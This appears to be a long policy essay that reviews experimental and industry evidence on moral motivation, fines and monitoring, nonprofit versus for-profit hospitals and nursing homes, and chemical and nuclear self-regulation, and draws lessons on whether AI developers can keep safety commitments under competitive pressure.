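The market made no significant difference in either row, but repetition made a large one. Ten rounds give people more chances to lapse, but the effect remained, though smaller, when Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price. By that measure, about 57% accepted 10 francs or less in both versions. Participants did not become steadily less moral over the rounds. About 40% of those who decided repeatedly outside a market named the same price every time. The others held a higher standard in some rounds than others, possibly because a generous choice made them feel entitled to a selfish one, which psychologists call moral licensing.

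Participants probably knew that taking the money was wrong. In a separate group of 62 people, 61 said that most others would call it inappropriate. Knowing the norm did not guarantee that people always followed it.

This matters for safety commitments because a developer has to keep them at every launch. A company that holds back nine models and releases the tenth with a weak safeguard has still released a dangerous model. If it had a 95% chance of keeping its commitments at each launch, independently of the others, it would keep them at all ten only about 60% of the time.

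The dispute over the mice also shows how much a result can depend on one experimental design. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues therefore had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and randomly divided 18,123 participants among the experiments. In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and those in the competitive version earned a bonus if they claimed more than a rival. In another, 25 people competed for £10 and then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity.

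On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the competitive group would act less morally than one from the comparison group about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. Results varied considerably between designs. Four showed clear evidence of harm and one showed clear evidence of benefit, and Huber and colleagues estimate that a single design could plausibly give anything from a moderate harmful effect to a small or moderate beneficial one.

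In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut precautions because doing so helps them win. The closest counterparts among the 45 designs are the 26 in which immoral conduct could improve a participant's chance of winning. Huber and colleagues found no reliable difference between these and the rest, although they had too few designs to detect a modest one. This does not refute the race model, or Shleifer's argument that competition makes ethical conduct harder to afford. An online participant competing with strangers for a few pounds has no investors to satisfy and will not go out of business by behaving well. But the results count against the idea that competition reliably corrupts people whatever the setting.

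### Fines and monitoring

The best-known evidence for crowding out is a field experiment at day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents arrived late, a teacher had to stay behind with their children. Gneezy and Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), recorded late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels for delays of more than ten minutes at six centres, while four others continued without one. Lateness rose to roughly double its earlier level, according to a summary by the consultancy Zviran. When the centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, lateness did not fall back.

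One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teacher, and the fine turned her time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that a penalty can give people new information. Parents had not known what would happen if they were often late. The fine may have taught them that the worst consequence was a small charge, and they would still have known this after the fine was removed. Similarly, a weak first penalty for breaking a safety commitment could show AI developers that the consequences are minor.

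Only ten centres took part, and later experience suggests that much depends on how a fine is designed and explained. A French city that fined parents for lateness had the opposite result after a year. It had involved parents in planning the scheme and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff, not by its cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could exclude children as a last resort. These features make it harder for parents to treat the fine as the price of a service, although the French case cannot show which of them mattered.

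Monitoring can also weaken motivation. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one participant, the agent, 120 points. The agent could give some to another participant, the principal, who received double the amount. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the decision free. With a minimum of 10 points, agents gave 17.5 on average, compared with 23 when left free. Purely selfish agents would have given more under the minimum, 10 points instead of nothing. Some agents saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and gave less than they otherwise would have.

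*Hidden Costs of Control* (Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner, 2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants. It largely confirmed that control weakens some people's willingness to give, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the benefits of control. These results give regulators much less reason for concern than the original did. In the inequality M + R + pF ≥ G, a fine backfires only if it lowers M by more than it raises the expected punishment, pF. That is most likely when pF is small, as it was in Haifa.

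### Penalties that reassure the willing

Penalties can also support motivation, particularly when people are willing to do their part but do not want others to take advantage of them. Economists often study this with a game in which players choose how much to put into a common pot. Four people each receive 20 tokens, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of them. The group receives 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the contributor gets back only 0.4, so a selfish person gives nothing. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr found that about half of their 44 participants would give more if the others gave more. Just under a third would give nothing, whatever the others did.

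People who are willing to contribute to a group tend to give less once they see others giving nothing. In Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), participants could pay to reduce one another's earnings, and contributions rose sharply. Some people no doubt gave more out of fear, but the threat also let willing people contribute with less risk of being exploited.

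A developer that would gladly delay a dangerous model if its rivals did the same is much like the willing contributors. An industry-wide penalty gives it some assurance that its rivals will delay too. The developer may also resent such a rule less than agents resented a minimum set by their own principal, because a law for everyone need not imply that any one company is untrustworthy. Sending an inspector to a single firm on suspicion could cause more resentment.

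These experiments suggest that a penalty damages ethos most when it is small, looks like a fee and replaces a sense of obligation. It is more likely to support ethos when it is large enough to make unwilling people comply and when everyone can see that it applies to their competitors. For AI, the risk that penalties crowd out ethos is therefore a better argument against token fines than against enforcement in general.

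### From a coin toss to a launch decision

The stakes in these experiments were tiny compared with a launch worth billions, and the bankers could win at most about $200. Rahwan and colleagues cite evidence that people cheat about as much for larger rewards as for smaller ones, but no laboratory experiment has tested rewards as large as the value of an AI company. A person who would not lie for $200 might still find reasons to call a weak classifier adequate when the company's lead and the value of thousands of colleagues' shares depend on it. The participants had also made no public promise, so the experiments measure honesty and generosity more directly than whether people keep commitments.

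Experiments assign people to groups at random so that the groups are alike, whereas companies choose their staff and staff choose their employers. This selection could help a developer with a strong mission. In one version of the mouse experiment, 27.1% of participants refused to let the mouse die even for €50, according to Falk and Szech, as quoted in *Markets Tempt*. A company could try to recruit people like these, but it would have to recognise them at an interview and keep them once they disagreed with a launch.

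How much such people achieve depends on who can stop the release. If 27.1% of candidates would refuse at any price, a committee of five chosen at random would include at least one of them about 79% of the time. That person can block the release if every member has a veto, but can only try to persuade if the chief executive makes the final decision, as OpenAI's policy allows. The coin-toss experiments cannot show how a real committee would decide, because each participant decided alone. Discussion might strengthen a hesitant member's scruples, or it might leave no member feeling responsible.

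The Asia Pacific bankers also tossed coins for a charity affiliated with their bank. Rahwan and colleagues found that they reported about as many wins for the charity as when they could keep the money, with no significant difference. People may therefore be as ready to bend a rule for a good cause as for their own gain. This is a particular risk for an AI developer whose staff believe the world will be safer if their company stays ahead, because they could break a safety commitment and feel they were serving the mission.

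## Nonprofit and for-profit organisations compared

Horwitz and Nichols (2007) report in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* that slightly fewer than two-thirds of general hospitals in American cities are nonprofit, with the rest split about equally between for-profit and government hospitals. All three types work under the same payment rules, often a few miles apart, and their decisions involve large sums of money. Researchers can therefore study whether hospitals with a charitable mission behave better when their conduct is hard to check, and whether any difference persists when they compete with for-profit hospitals.

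An organisation's legal form is only a rough guide to its ethos. Some economists think nonprofit hospitals in effect seek profit, which their senior doctors take as salaries and perks. A nonprofit's good behaviour could also come from the legal ban on distributing profits (the non-distribution constraint) rather than from care for its mission.

### Billing Medicare

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, pays hospitals a fixed fee that depends on the patient's diagnosis. Upcoding means moving a patient to a diagnosis that pays more. *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (Silverman and Skinner, 2001) looked mainly at pneumonia and respiratory infections, which are often hard to tell apart, although respiratory infections paid about $2,000 more. A hospital that chose the higher-paying diagnosis could usually have defended it.

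Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the most expensive category rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit status. But Silverman and Skinner found some evidence that nonprofits in heavily for-profit markets upcoded almost as much as their for-profit rivals.

These figures may partly reflect skill. Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, point out that upcoding takes trained staff and sophisticated software, and that it ranges from careful record-keeping to fraud. They studied a 1988 rule change that made recording complications much more profitable. A typical hospital had an operating margin below 2%, and more aggressive coding could add five percentage points or more.

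For each hospital, Dafny and Dranove estimated how much extra Medicare revenue it would receive if it recorded complications for every patient whose diagnosis allowed them. A falling figure means the hospital is capturing more of that revenue. Between 1988 and 1989, the median fell from 6.3% to 5.7% among all hospitals, but from 6.0% to 4.8% among members of for-profit chains. Members of nonprofit chains had figures similar to those of hospitals in general, even though they could also share software and specialists. Skill alone therefore probably does not explain why for-profit hospitals upcoded more.

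### Replacing the scrupulous managers

Some of the hospitals that passed up this money soon came under for-profit management. From 1989 to 1992, 76 independent hospitals in Dafny and Dranove's sample joined for-profit chains, including 44 nonprofits. Most hospitals that joined such chains kept their buildings and hired a for-profit company to run the hospital. On average, 3.3% of independent hospitals joined a for-profit chain in those years. The fifth of hospitals with the most unused room to upcode were between 2.4 and 2.9 percentage points more likely to join than the fifth with the least. After joining, hospitals upcoded more than similar hospitals that had stayed independent.

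Dafny and Dranove found no such pattern before the rule change, or after 1992, when federal investigators had begun to pursue health-care fraud in earnest. Room to upcode also did not predict which hospitals joined nonprofit chains. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 76 cases, but the timing makes other explanations less likely.

Investors may favour the less scrupulous of two AI developers, and evidence from the hospitals suggests that a similar selection can happen inside an organisation that remains legally nonprofit, even if its board doesn't intend it. Dafny and Dranove suggest that some boards may not have known how the new managers planned to raise revenue, and that others may have seen outside management as a last resort to keep the hospital open and felt that they were no longer responsible for the billing once they had brought it in.

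Silverman and Skinner report that upcoding dropped significantly after 1996 in response to lawsuits and bad publicity. Becker, Kessler and McClellan (2004), in *Detecting Medicare Abuse*, used differences in state spending on fraud investigators between 1994 and 1998. Where spending rose, acute-care bills fell more at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofits, and more at nonprofits than at public hospitals. They found no sign that these reductions harmed patients' health.

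One likely reason is that for-profit hospitals had more abusive billing to cut. However, Becker and colleagues could not detect an effect of enforcement spending on hospitals as a whole, possibly because states with more fraud also spend more on fighting it. Their results are therefore evidence of which hospitals respond most, but only weak evidence of how much an extra dollar of enforcement achieves.

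Medicare also responded by reducing the annual increase in its fees for all hospitals, including those that had not upcoded. Hospitals that had coded honestly thus lost revenue because others had not. Similarly, a rule that imposed the same costs on all AI developers without catching the careless ones could make a strong ethos more expensive to maintain.

### New money and unprofitable patients

Nonprofit hospitals look much less distinctive in Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000). In 1990 California began paying large sums to hospitals that treated many poor patients. A hospital qualified if at least 25% of its costs came from patients who were uninsured or covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. An average hospital just below that threshold could gain about $3 million by attracting a few more such patients.

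The payments made Medicaid patients profitable but left uninsured patients as costly as before. Duggan followed 397 hospitals and found that private hospitals, both nonprofit and for-profit, drew Medicaid patients away from public ones. The public hospitals' share of Medicaid patients fell from over 42% to 29% in five years, while their share of uninsured patients rose from 38% to 48%. Nonprofits pursued the profitable patients about as eagerly as for-profit hospitals did and were no more willing to take uninsured patients.

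Both kinds of private hospital also kept the money. For every $100 received, a nonprofit's net worth rose by about $85 and a for-profit hospital's by about $100, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospitals put most of this money into financial assets, and Duggan found no significant increase in spending on care, buildings or equipment. He concluded that the people who run nonprofit hospitals are no more altruistic than those who run for-profit ones. Nonprofits might still have been saving for later care, which a study covering five years of payments could miss. Hospitals also receive fewer donations and less volunteer labour than most nonprofits, so the findings may not apply to organisations with more committed supporters.

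Duggan's results are compatible with those on upcoding. California wanted hospitals to admit more Medicaid patients, whereas a hospital that upcoded might have to misstate a diagnosis. Managers could want revenue equally but differ in how far they would bend a rule to get it. Similarly, an AI developer with a sincere safety mission might compete as hard as any other for customers and still keep an explicit promise. But its mission would be a poor predictor of what it did where it had made no promise.

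Horwitz and Nichols provide evidence that competition changes what nonprofits do even when no rule is involved. They examined 45 medical services in urban hospitals from 1988 to 2005 and compared markets where for-profit hospitals had more than 15% of the business with markets where they had less than 10%. The table gives four of the results for nonprofits.

| Service | Usual profitability | Chance that a nonprofit offers it where for-profits are common |
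|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery | High | 4.8 percentage points higher |
| Magnetic resonance imaging | High | 5.8 points higher |
| HIV/AIDS treatment | Low | 5.9 points lower |
| Psychiatric emergency care | Low | 6.0 points lower |

Home health care and skilled nursing were especially profitable from about 1993 to 1997. During those years, nonprofits with many for-profit rivals were more likely than other nonprofits to offer these services. Those nonprofits also withdrew from the services more sharply once the profits had gone.

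Horwitz and Nichols think that many nonprofits try to provide as much care as they can without losing money. Suppose a hospital with this aim earns $10 million from heart surgery and uses $8 million to cover a psychiatric emergency ward's losses. A for-profit rival then takes half the heart patients. The hospital has only $5 million left for the ward and must shrink it or find other profitable work, although its managers care about psychiatric patients as much as before. Commercial pressure can therefore change what an organisation does even if its values stay the same. An AI developer that pays for safety research from its sales could be in the same position.

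The results are harder to reconcile with two other accounts of nonprofits. If nonprofit hospitals tried to fill gaps in their community's care, they would offer more unprofitable services where for-profit hospitals neglect those services, but they offered fewer. If they were all really seeking profit, their rivals' ownership should make no difference.

However, for-profit hospitals may choose to open where patients want profitable treatments, which would produce the same pattern even if they had no influence on nonprofits. Horwitz and Nichols controlled for local age, income, education and many other factors, and found similar results when they classified each market by its initial ownership mix. Following the same cities over time gave only weak confirmation, partly because ownership changes slowly. In *Rural Hospital Ownership* (2011), they again found that nonprofits offered fewer unprofitable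 services when they had for-profit competitors nearby. But rural nonprofits were still more likely than for-profit hospitals to offer such services, and they responded less to changes in profitability.

Competition from for-profit hospitals can also reduce waste. Kessler and McClellan's *The Effects of Hospital Ownership on Medical Productivity* found that areas with for-profit hospitals spent about 2.4% less on older patients with heart attacks, with virtually the same health outcomes. But for Medicare as a whole, spending in 1995 was higher in areas where every hospital bed was for-profit ($5,172 per person) than in areas where every bed was nonprofit ($4,440), according to California Healthline's *For-Profit Hospitals*.

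### Nursing homes under inspection

Contract failure is a particular worry in nursing homes, where a frail resident may be unable to complain about poor care or move elsewhere. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies that compared the two kinds of home. According to *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, all the statistically significant differences favoured nonprofits in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in three. The other studies had mixed results or found no significant difference.

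When the reviewers pooled the results, nonprofit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had about 9% lower odds of a pressure ulcer, a wound that often develops when carers move a patient too rarely. Nonprofits also used physical restraints somewhat less and had fewer failings in official inspections, but chance could explain both differences. The reviewers estimated that American residents would have 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if all homes were nonprofit. They cautioned that many other factors may affect the quality of an individual home.

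Nursing homes are already regulated, so studies comparing nonprofit and for-profit homes show what ethos may add to enforcement, not how nonprofit homes would behave without inspections. In Germany, statutory auditors examine every home, so both kinds face the same inspections. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used audits of 10,168 homes and still found lower quality at for-profit homes in five of six categories. However, for-profit homes charged about 10% less, so the lower price may explain some of the difference in quality.

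Selection complicates all these comparisons. If healthier or better-informed people choose nonprofit homes, those homes will look better than they are. If conscientious nurses prefer to work for nonprofits, their better care is part of the effect of the organisation's ethos, because the ethos attracted them. But turning every home into a nonprofit would not create more conscientious nurses, so in that case the estimate of 7,000 ulcers would be too high.

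Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) dealt with patient selection more directly in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, a study of American nursing homes owned by private-equity firms. These firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, so the researchers used distance to separate the effect of the owner from differences between patients. Among Medicare patients whose choice of home depended on distance, private-equity ownership raised short-term deaths by about 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined.

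This study compares types of owner, so it does not directly test nonprofit status. It suggests that the strength and urgency of the profit motive matter as well as its presence. It also shows the limits of inspection, since the homes stayed under the same regulators when their owners changed.

### Mutual lenders and a microfinance bank

A mutual savings institution belongs to its depositors, while a stock institution belongs to shareholders. Benjamin Esty compared the risks the two took in the American industry during the 1980s, when many lenders failed, in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (1997). Stock institutions had more variable profits and invested more in risky assets. Institutions that converted from mutual to stock ownership took more risk afterwards, so it is less likely that customers or locations alone explain the difference.

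A mutual bank may take less risk than a shareholder-owned bank even if the two have the same ethos. When a risky investment succeeds, shareholders keep the profit, but when it fails, the deposit insurer bears much of the loss. A mutual's owners have less to gain from such risks. An AI developer's investors face a similar temptation when other people would bear the harm. Ownership rules can reduce that temptation without changing anyone's values, but only while the rules remain in place.

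Compartamos, a Mexican lender, is a well-known example of alleged mission drift, in which an organisation's conduct gradually moves away from its professed mission. It began in 1990 as a nonprofit that made small loans to poor people, mostly women. In 2000 it moved its lending into a for-profit company, and in 2007 its owners sold about 30% of the shares to the public for roughly $450 million. At the time, borrowers were paying close to 100% a year in interest and tax. Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh to free poor people from moneylenders, accused Compartamos of becoming a moneylender itself.

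Defenders of Compartamos pointed out that profits and outside capital had helped it grow from about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 to more than 600,000 by the end of 2006, and that many of these borrowers had few other places to borrow. The lender had also charged very high rates before it became a company, so the conversion did not create them. It did, however, allow the owners to collect the profits those rates produced.

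The Compartamos case is ambiguous because growth served both the mission and the investors. Compartamos could justify each step towards commercial finance as a way to reach more poor people, and no single step required anyone to abandon the original purpose. Individual borrowers' outcomes, good or bad, would not settle whether it had drifted, and the founders had set no limit on interest rates or profits against which outsiders could judge it. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they raise capital to stay at the frontier, where they say they can do most for safety, and OpenAI's change of legal form raises this difficulty directly.

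### Advertised and perceived values

Legal form and history are indirect evidence of what an organisation's members believe. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales tried to measure culture itself in *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015). They first collected the values that large American companies advertised on their websites. Integrity was among the most common. They found no relationship between the advertised values and the companies' performance.

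They then used surveys in which employees judged whether managers' actions matched their words and whether managers were honest and ethical in business. Companies whose staff gave higher ratings performed better. Integrity could improve performance, or staff may think better of their managers when business is good. Either way, a company's own account of its values was a poor substitute for its employees' view. Anyone assessing an AI developer's ethos should therefore give more weight to confidential staff surveys than to a mission statement, particularly because whether managers' actions match their words is close to whether they keep commitments.

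Guiso and colleagues also found lower perceived integrity at companies listed on a stock exchange than at private ones. They argued that shareholder pressure makes integrity harder to sustain, because its costs appear at once while its benefits come slowly and are hard to see. But companies choose whether to list, and those that do may already differ in size, age or ambition. The companies surveyed had also applied to be named among the best employers, so the worst workplaces were probably missing. The finding is a reason to watch Anthropic's conduct after its stock-market listing, although an average across industries cannot predict what one company will do.

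### From hospital markets to an AI race

Upcoding is probably the closest parallel to a broken AI safety commitment, because the hospital gains at the expense of an outsider who cannot easily prove that anything was wrong. Nonprofit hospitals upcoded less on average, but they made up most of the industry, whereas a mission-driven AI developer competes mainly with companies that answer to investors. The relevant comparison is therefore with nonprofits in heavily for-profit markets, where Silverman and Skinner found that most of the difference between nonprofits and for-profits had disappeared.

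Competition may also put more pressure on ethos in an AI race than in a hospital market. A hospital that codes honestly loses some revenue, but Medicare sets the hospital's fees, and patients still need treatment nearby. An AI developer that delays a model has no such protection. Hospitals can also pay for much of their work from steady fees, while frontier developers need very large investments before they know whether a model will succeed.

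However, a single conscientious AI developer makes up a larger share of its industry than any one hospital does. Some economists think that trustworthy nonprofits can raise standards among their for-profit competitors, because customers come to expect better. Most of the hospital evidence here suggests that for-profits influence nonprofits instead, but some AI developers publish their standards and challenge rivals to match them, which hospitals seldom do.

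The size of the harm also matters. Slightly lower odds of a pressure ulcer are worthwhile because each case avoided spares someone pain, and Medicare could absorb the cost of the nonprofits' upcoding and correct it later. But a safety commitment has to hold at every launch, which a modest average improvement would not ensure.

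## Industry self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that only people living within a few miles of a factory distinguished one company from another. The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 had put American nuclear utilities in a similar position. Companies in both industries responded by setting common standards and policing themselves. When one firm's carelessness can harm all the others, pressure from those firms might sustain conduct that a single conscientious firm could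 not keep up alone.

### A code without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s and made participation a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering areas from pollution to emergency planning. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop describe it as an attempt to change corporate culture fundamentally. By 2000, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it.

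The codes specified what companies should do but set no results for them to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members called its enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but never did, and competition law limited its power to punish members in other ways.

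King and Lenox considered that the programme might work without penalties if executives felt ashamed in front of their peers, absorbed new norms or learned cheaper ways to cut pollution. But they also considered that companies might adopt it only on paper and use their membership to escape scrutiny.

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government record of emissions from individual factories. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a factory of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each factory by how far it was above or below that level. A firm's score was the average of its factories' scores, weighted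 by factory size.

Members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but non-members accounted for most of the acceleration in improvement. In the firm-level estimates, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2.

These comparisons could mislead if members differed from other firms in ways the data missed, such as reporting their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox therefore also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left the programme. Members still appeared to do worse, but chance could explain the difference. Few firms joined or left, so this test could have missed a real effect. The results are good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed that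 improvement.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found clearer signs of harm. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods that account for firms choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year at the time, so the increase equalled roughly four years of progress.

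### Why careless firms benefit from membership

King and Lenox explain the result by adverse selection, in which an arrangement attracts those it would do best to exclude. If outsiders cannot tell careful members from careless ones, they will give both the same credit. That credit is worth most to the careless firm, which has more to fear from campaigners and lawsuits. The firm can also argue after an accident that it followed accepted practice. Once membership eases the pressure on it, the firm has less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

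Members were dirtier than comparable non-members in 1990, but this is poor evidence that Responsible Care attracted them. The association dates to 1872 and required its existing members to adopt the programme, so many had joined for other reasons. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, and they also tended to be dirtier than non-members, although the difference was only just statistically significant. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving to protect their reputations. The programme failed to keep poor performers out, but how many it attracted is uncertain.

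An AI safety code that any developer may sign has the same weakness. The Seoul signatories set their own risk thresholds, so a customer who sees a developer's name on the list learns little about how careful that developer is.

Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an effect less than a quarter as large, but one that still avoided $180 million in losses a year.

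Self-regulation may affect pollution and accidents differently because of who bears the harm. An explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its equipment, whereas much of the damage from pollution falls on neighbours. Even without enforcement, a shared code can help managers do what already serves their company. The theft of model weights harms an AI developer directly, as an explosion harms a chemical company, while a customer's use of the model to attack someone else harms outsiders, as pollution does. Voluntary standards are therefore more promising for security than for preventing misuse.

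### Outside certification

In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 Responsible Care facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only about 19 facilities answered all nine, according to figures in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the required information. From 2005 the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, required members to obtain certification from independent auditors and renew it every three years.

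Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. If a lack of outside checking was the main problem, certification should have helped. The emissions result is the stronger evidence because emissions are easier to measure. Accidents are rare, with only 150 in the 16 years covered by an earlier draft of the 2018 study, so that study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

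One likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices, so they could confirm that a company had goals, procedures and regular reviews without establishing that it polluted less. Li and colleagues also note that government regulation had caught up with the programme by 2002, which left less for certification to add. The limits of certifying management practices would also apply to an auditor who confirms that an AI developer followed its own safety framework, because the developer could comply fully with a weak framework.

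### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the year of the Three Mile Island accident. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees considers it a surprising success and calls the approach communitarian regulation. The title refers to the risk that another serious accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country, so even the best-run utility depended on the others to operate safely.

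INPO's teams include experienced staff on loan from other utilities, and they watch plant operators at work. In 2011 it was inspecting 66 sites, with 104 reactors, every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. An engineer who runs a similar reactor can recognise a careless crew even if it has broken no rule, which helps INPO assess qualities that courts and customers cannot verify. INPO also tries to shape what operators believe. Its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* lists attitudes to safety among the fundamental problems that Three Mile Island exposed, alongside hardware, procedures and training.

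INPO gives each plant a confidential rating. Its leaders read out the ratings at a private meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run utility hears the result in front of the executives whose businesses he is endangering. Keeping the ratings from the public probably makes staff more candid with inspectors, but it also prevents a plant's neighbours from using them to demand improvements.

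A poor rating can also cost a utility money, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers it when setting premiums. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell compared premiums based on each reactor's riskiness with the equal payments that federal law required of reactor owners, and concluded that risk-based premiums would produce more safety.

INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. The NRC is a regulatory backstop, an outside authority that can step in if self-regulation fails. King and Lenox, borrowing a phrase from Rees, call it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice disclosed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Two disclosures in about twenty years could mean that the threat was usually enough, or that INPO was reluctant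 to report the companies that fund it.

The scheme therefore combines all three forces that act on a safety commitment. INPO's principles and the executives' shame before their peers belong to ethos, insurance premiums are a commercial incentive, and the NRC provides external enforcement. INPO's inspections are harder to classify because the utilities control INPO jointly, but a plant manager cannot dictate its findings as he might dictate those of his own auditors. This independence from plant managers matters. When the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, monitored a sample of nuclear plants, it found that workers and NRC inspectors had reported many safety problems over the year, while the plants' internal auditors had identified none.

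Nobody knows how much each part contributed. All the American nuclear utilities joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time. The NRC was also not always a strong backstop. In the 1990s the Project On Government Oversight complained that the agency had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made.

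INPO impressed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which investigated the 2010 explosion of an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico. In *Safety is not proprietary*, the commission called for more effective government oversight but considered the oil industry's commitment to transforming its own safety culture even more important. However, it recommended self-policing only as a supplement to government oversight.

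### When firms keep a promise to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied facilities across many American industries that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to the government that they would look for their own violations and report them. Those that had committed were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

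Close surveillance and explicit threats thus had different effects. When inspections are frequent, a conscientious firm can trust that officials will probably catch its careless rivals, much as a common penalty reassures willing contributors in laboratory games. A firm that promises reform under threat may mainly want the official to leave it alone. The threats may have crowded out firms' own motives, or officials may have threatened firms that were less sincere to begin with.

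Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on firms' own sense of obligation but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations. They found that firms with poor compliance records, which most needed restraint, were the least likely to restrain themselves. This finding is a particular problem for the idea that ethos could substitute for law. A regulator could reasonably rely more on an AI developer that has kept expensive commitments before, but it would need independent information to identify such developers.

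### Reactors run for profit

Rees attributed part of INPO's success to limited competition. Regulators set traditional utilities' prices to cover their costs, so the utilities could spend on safety without losing customers. From the late 1990s, many states introduced competitive electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to earn their revenue in those markets. Critics feared that the new owners would compromise safety to save money.

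Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with those at reactors they kept, to separate the effect of a sale from national trends. She found that safety improved after the sales. In her summary for the London School of Economics, the improvements included fewer fires, fewer of the unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, and lower radiation exposure for workers. Such events are rare, so her estimates are imprecise, but the reactors also produced considerably more electricity after the sales without any apparent loss of safety.

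Her explanation is that a reactor costs little to run once it is built, so an owner in a competitive market loses heavily when it stops. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 more than its running costs on every megawatt-hour. Each day of a shutdown would cost the owner $480,000, on top of any repairs. Traditional utilities had less reason to worry about shutdowns because they could often pass their costs on to customers.

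The profit motive improved safety at nuclear plants, whereas more patients died after private-equity firms bought nursing homes. Carelessness quickly cost reactor owners money because a fault can close a reactor for months, but a nursing home that neglects a resident usually keeps earning money.

Even so, Hausman does not think commercial incentives are enough. Her explanation depends on a regulator that can shut unsafe plants, and the law limits what owners must pay after a catastrophe. Her data also cannot measure the risk of catastrophe directly. An owner who expects to close a plant soon might skip repairs, because it has few future profits to protect.

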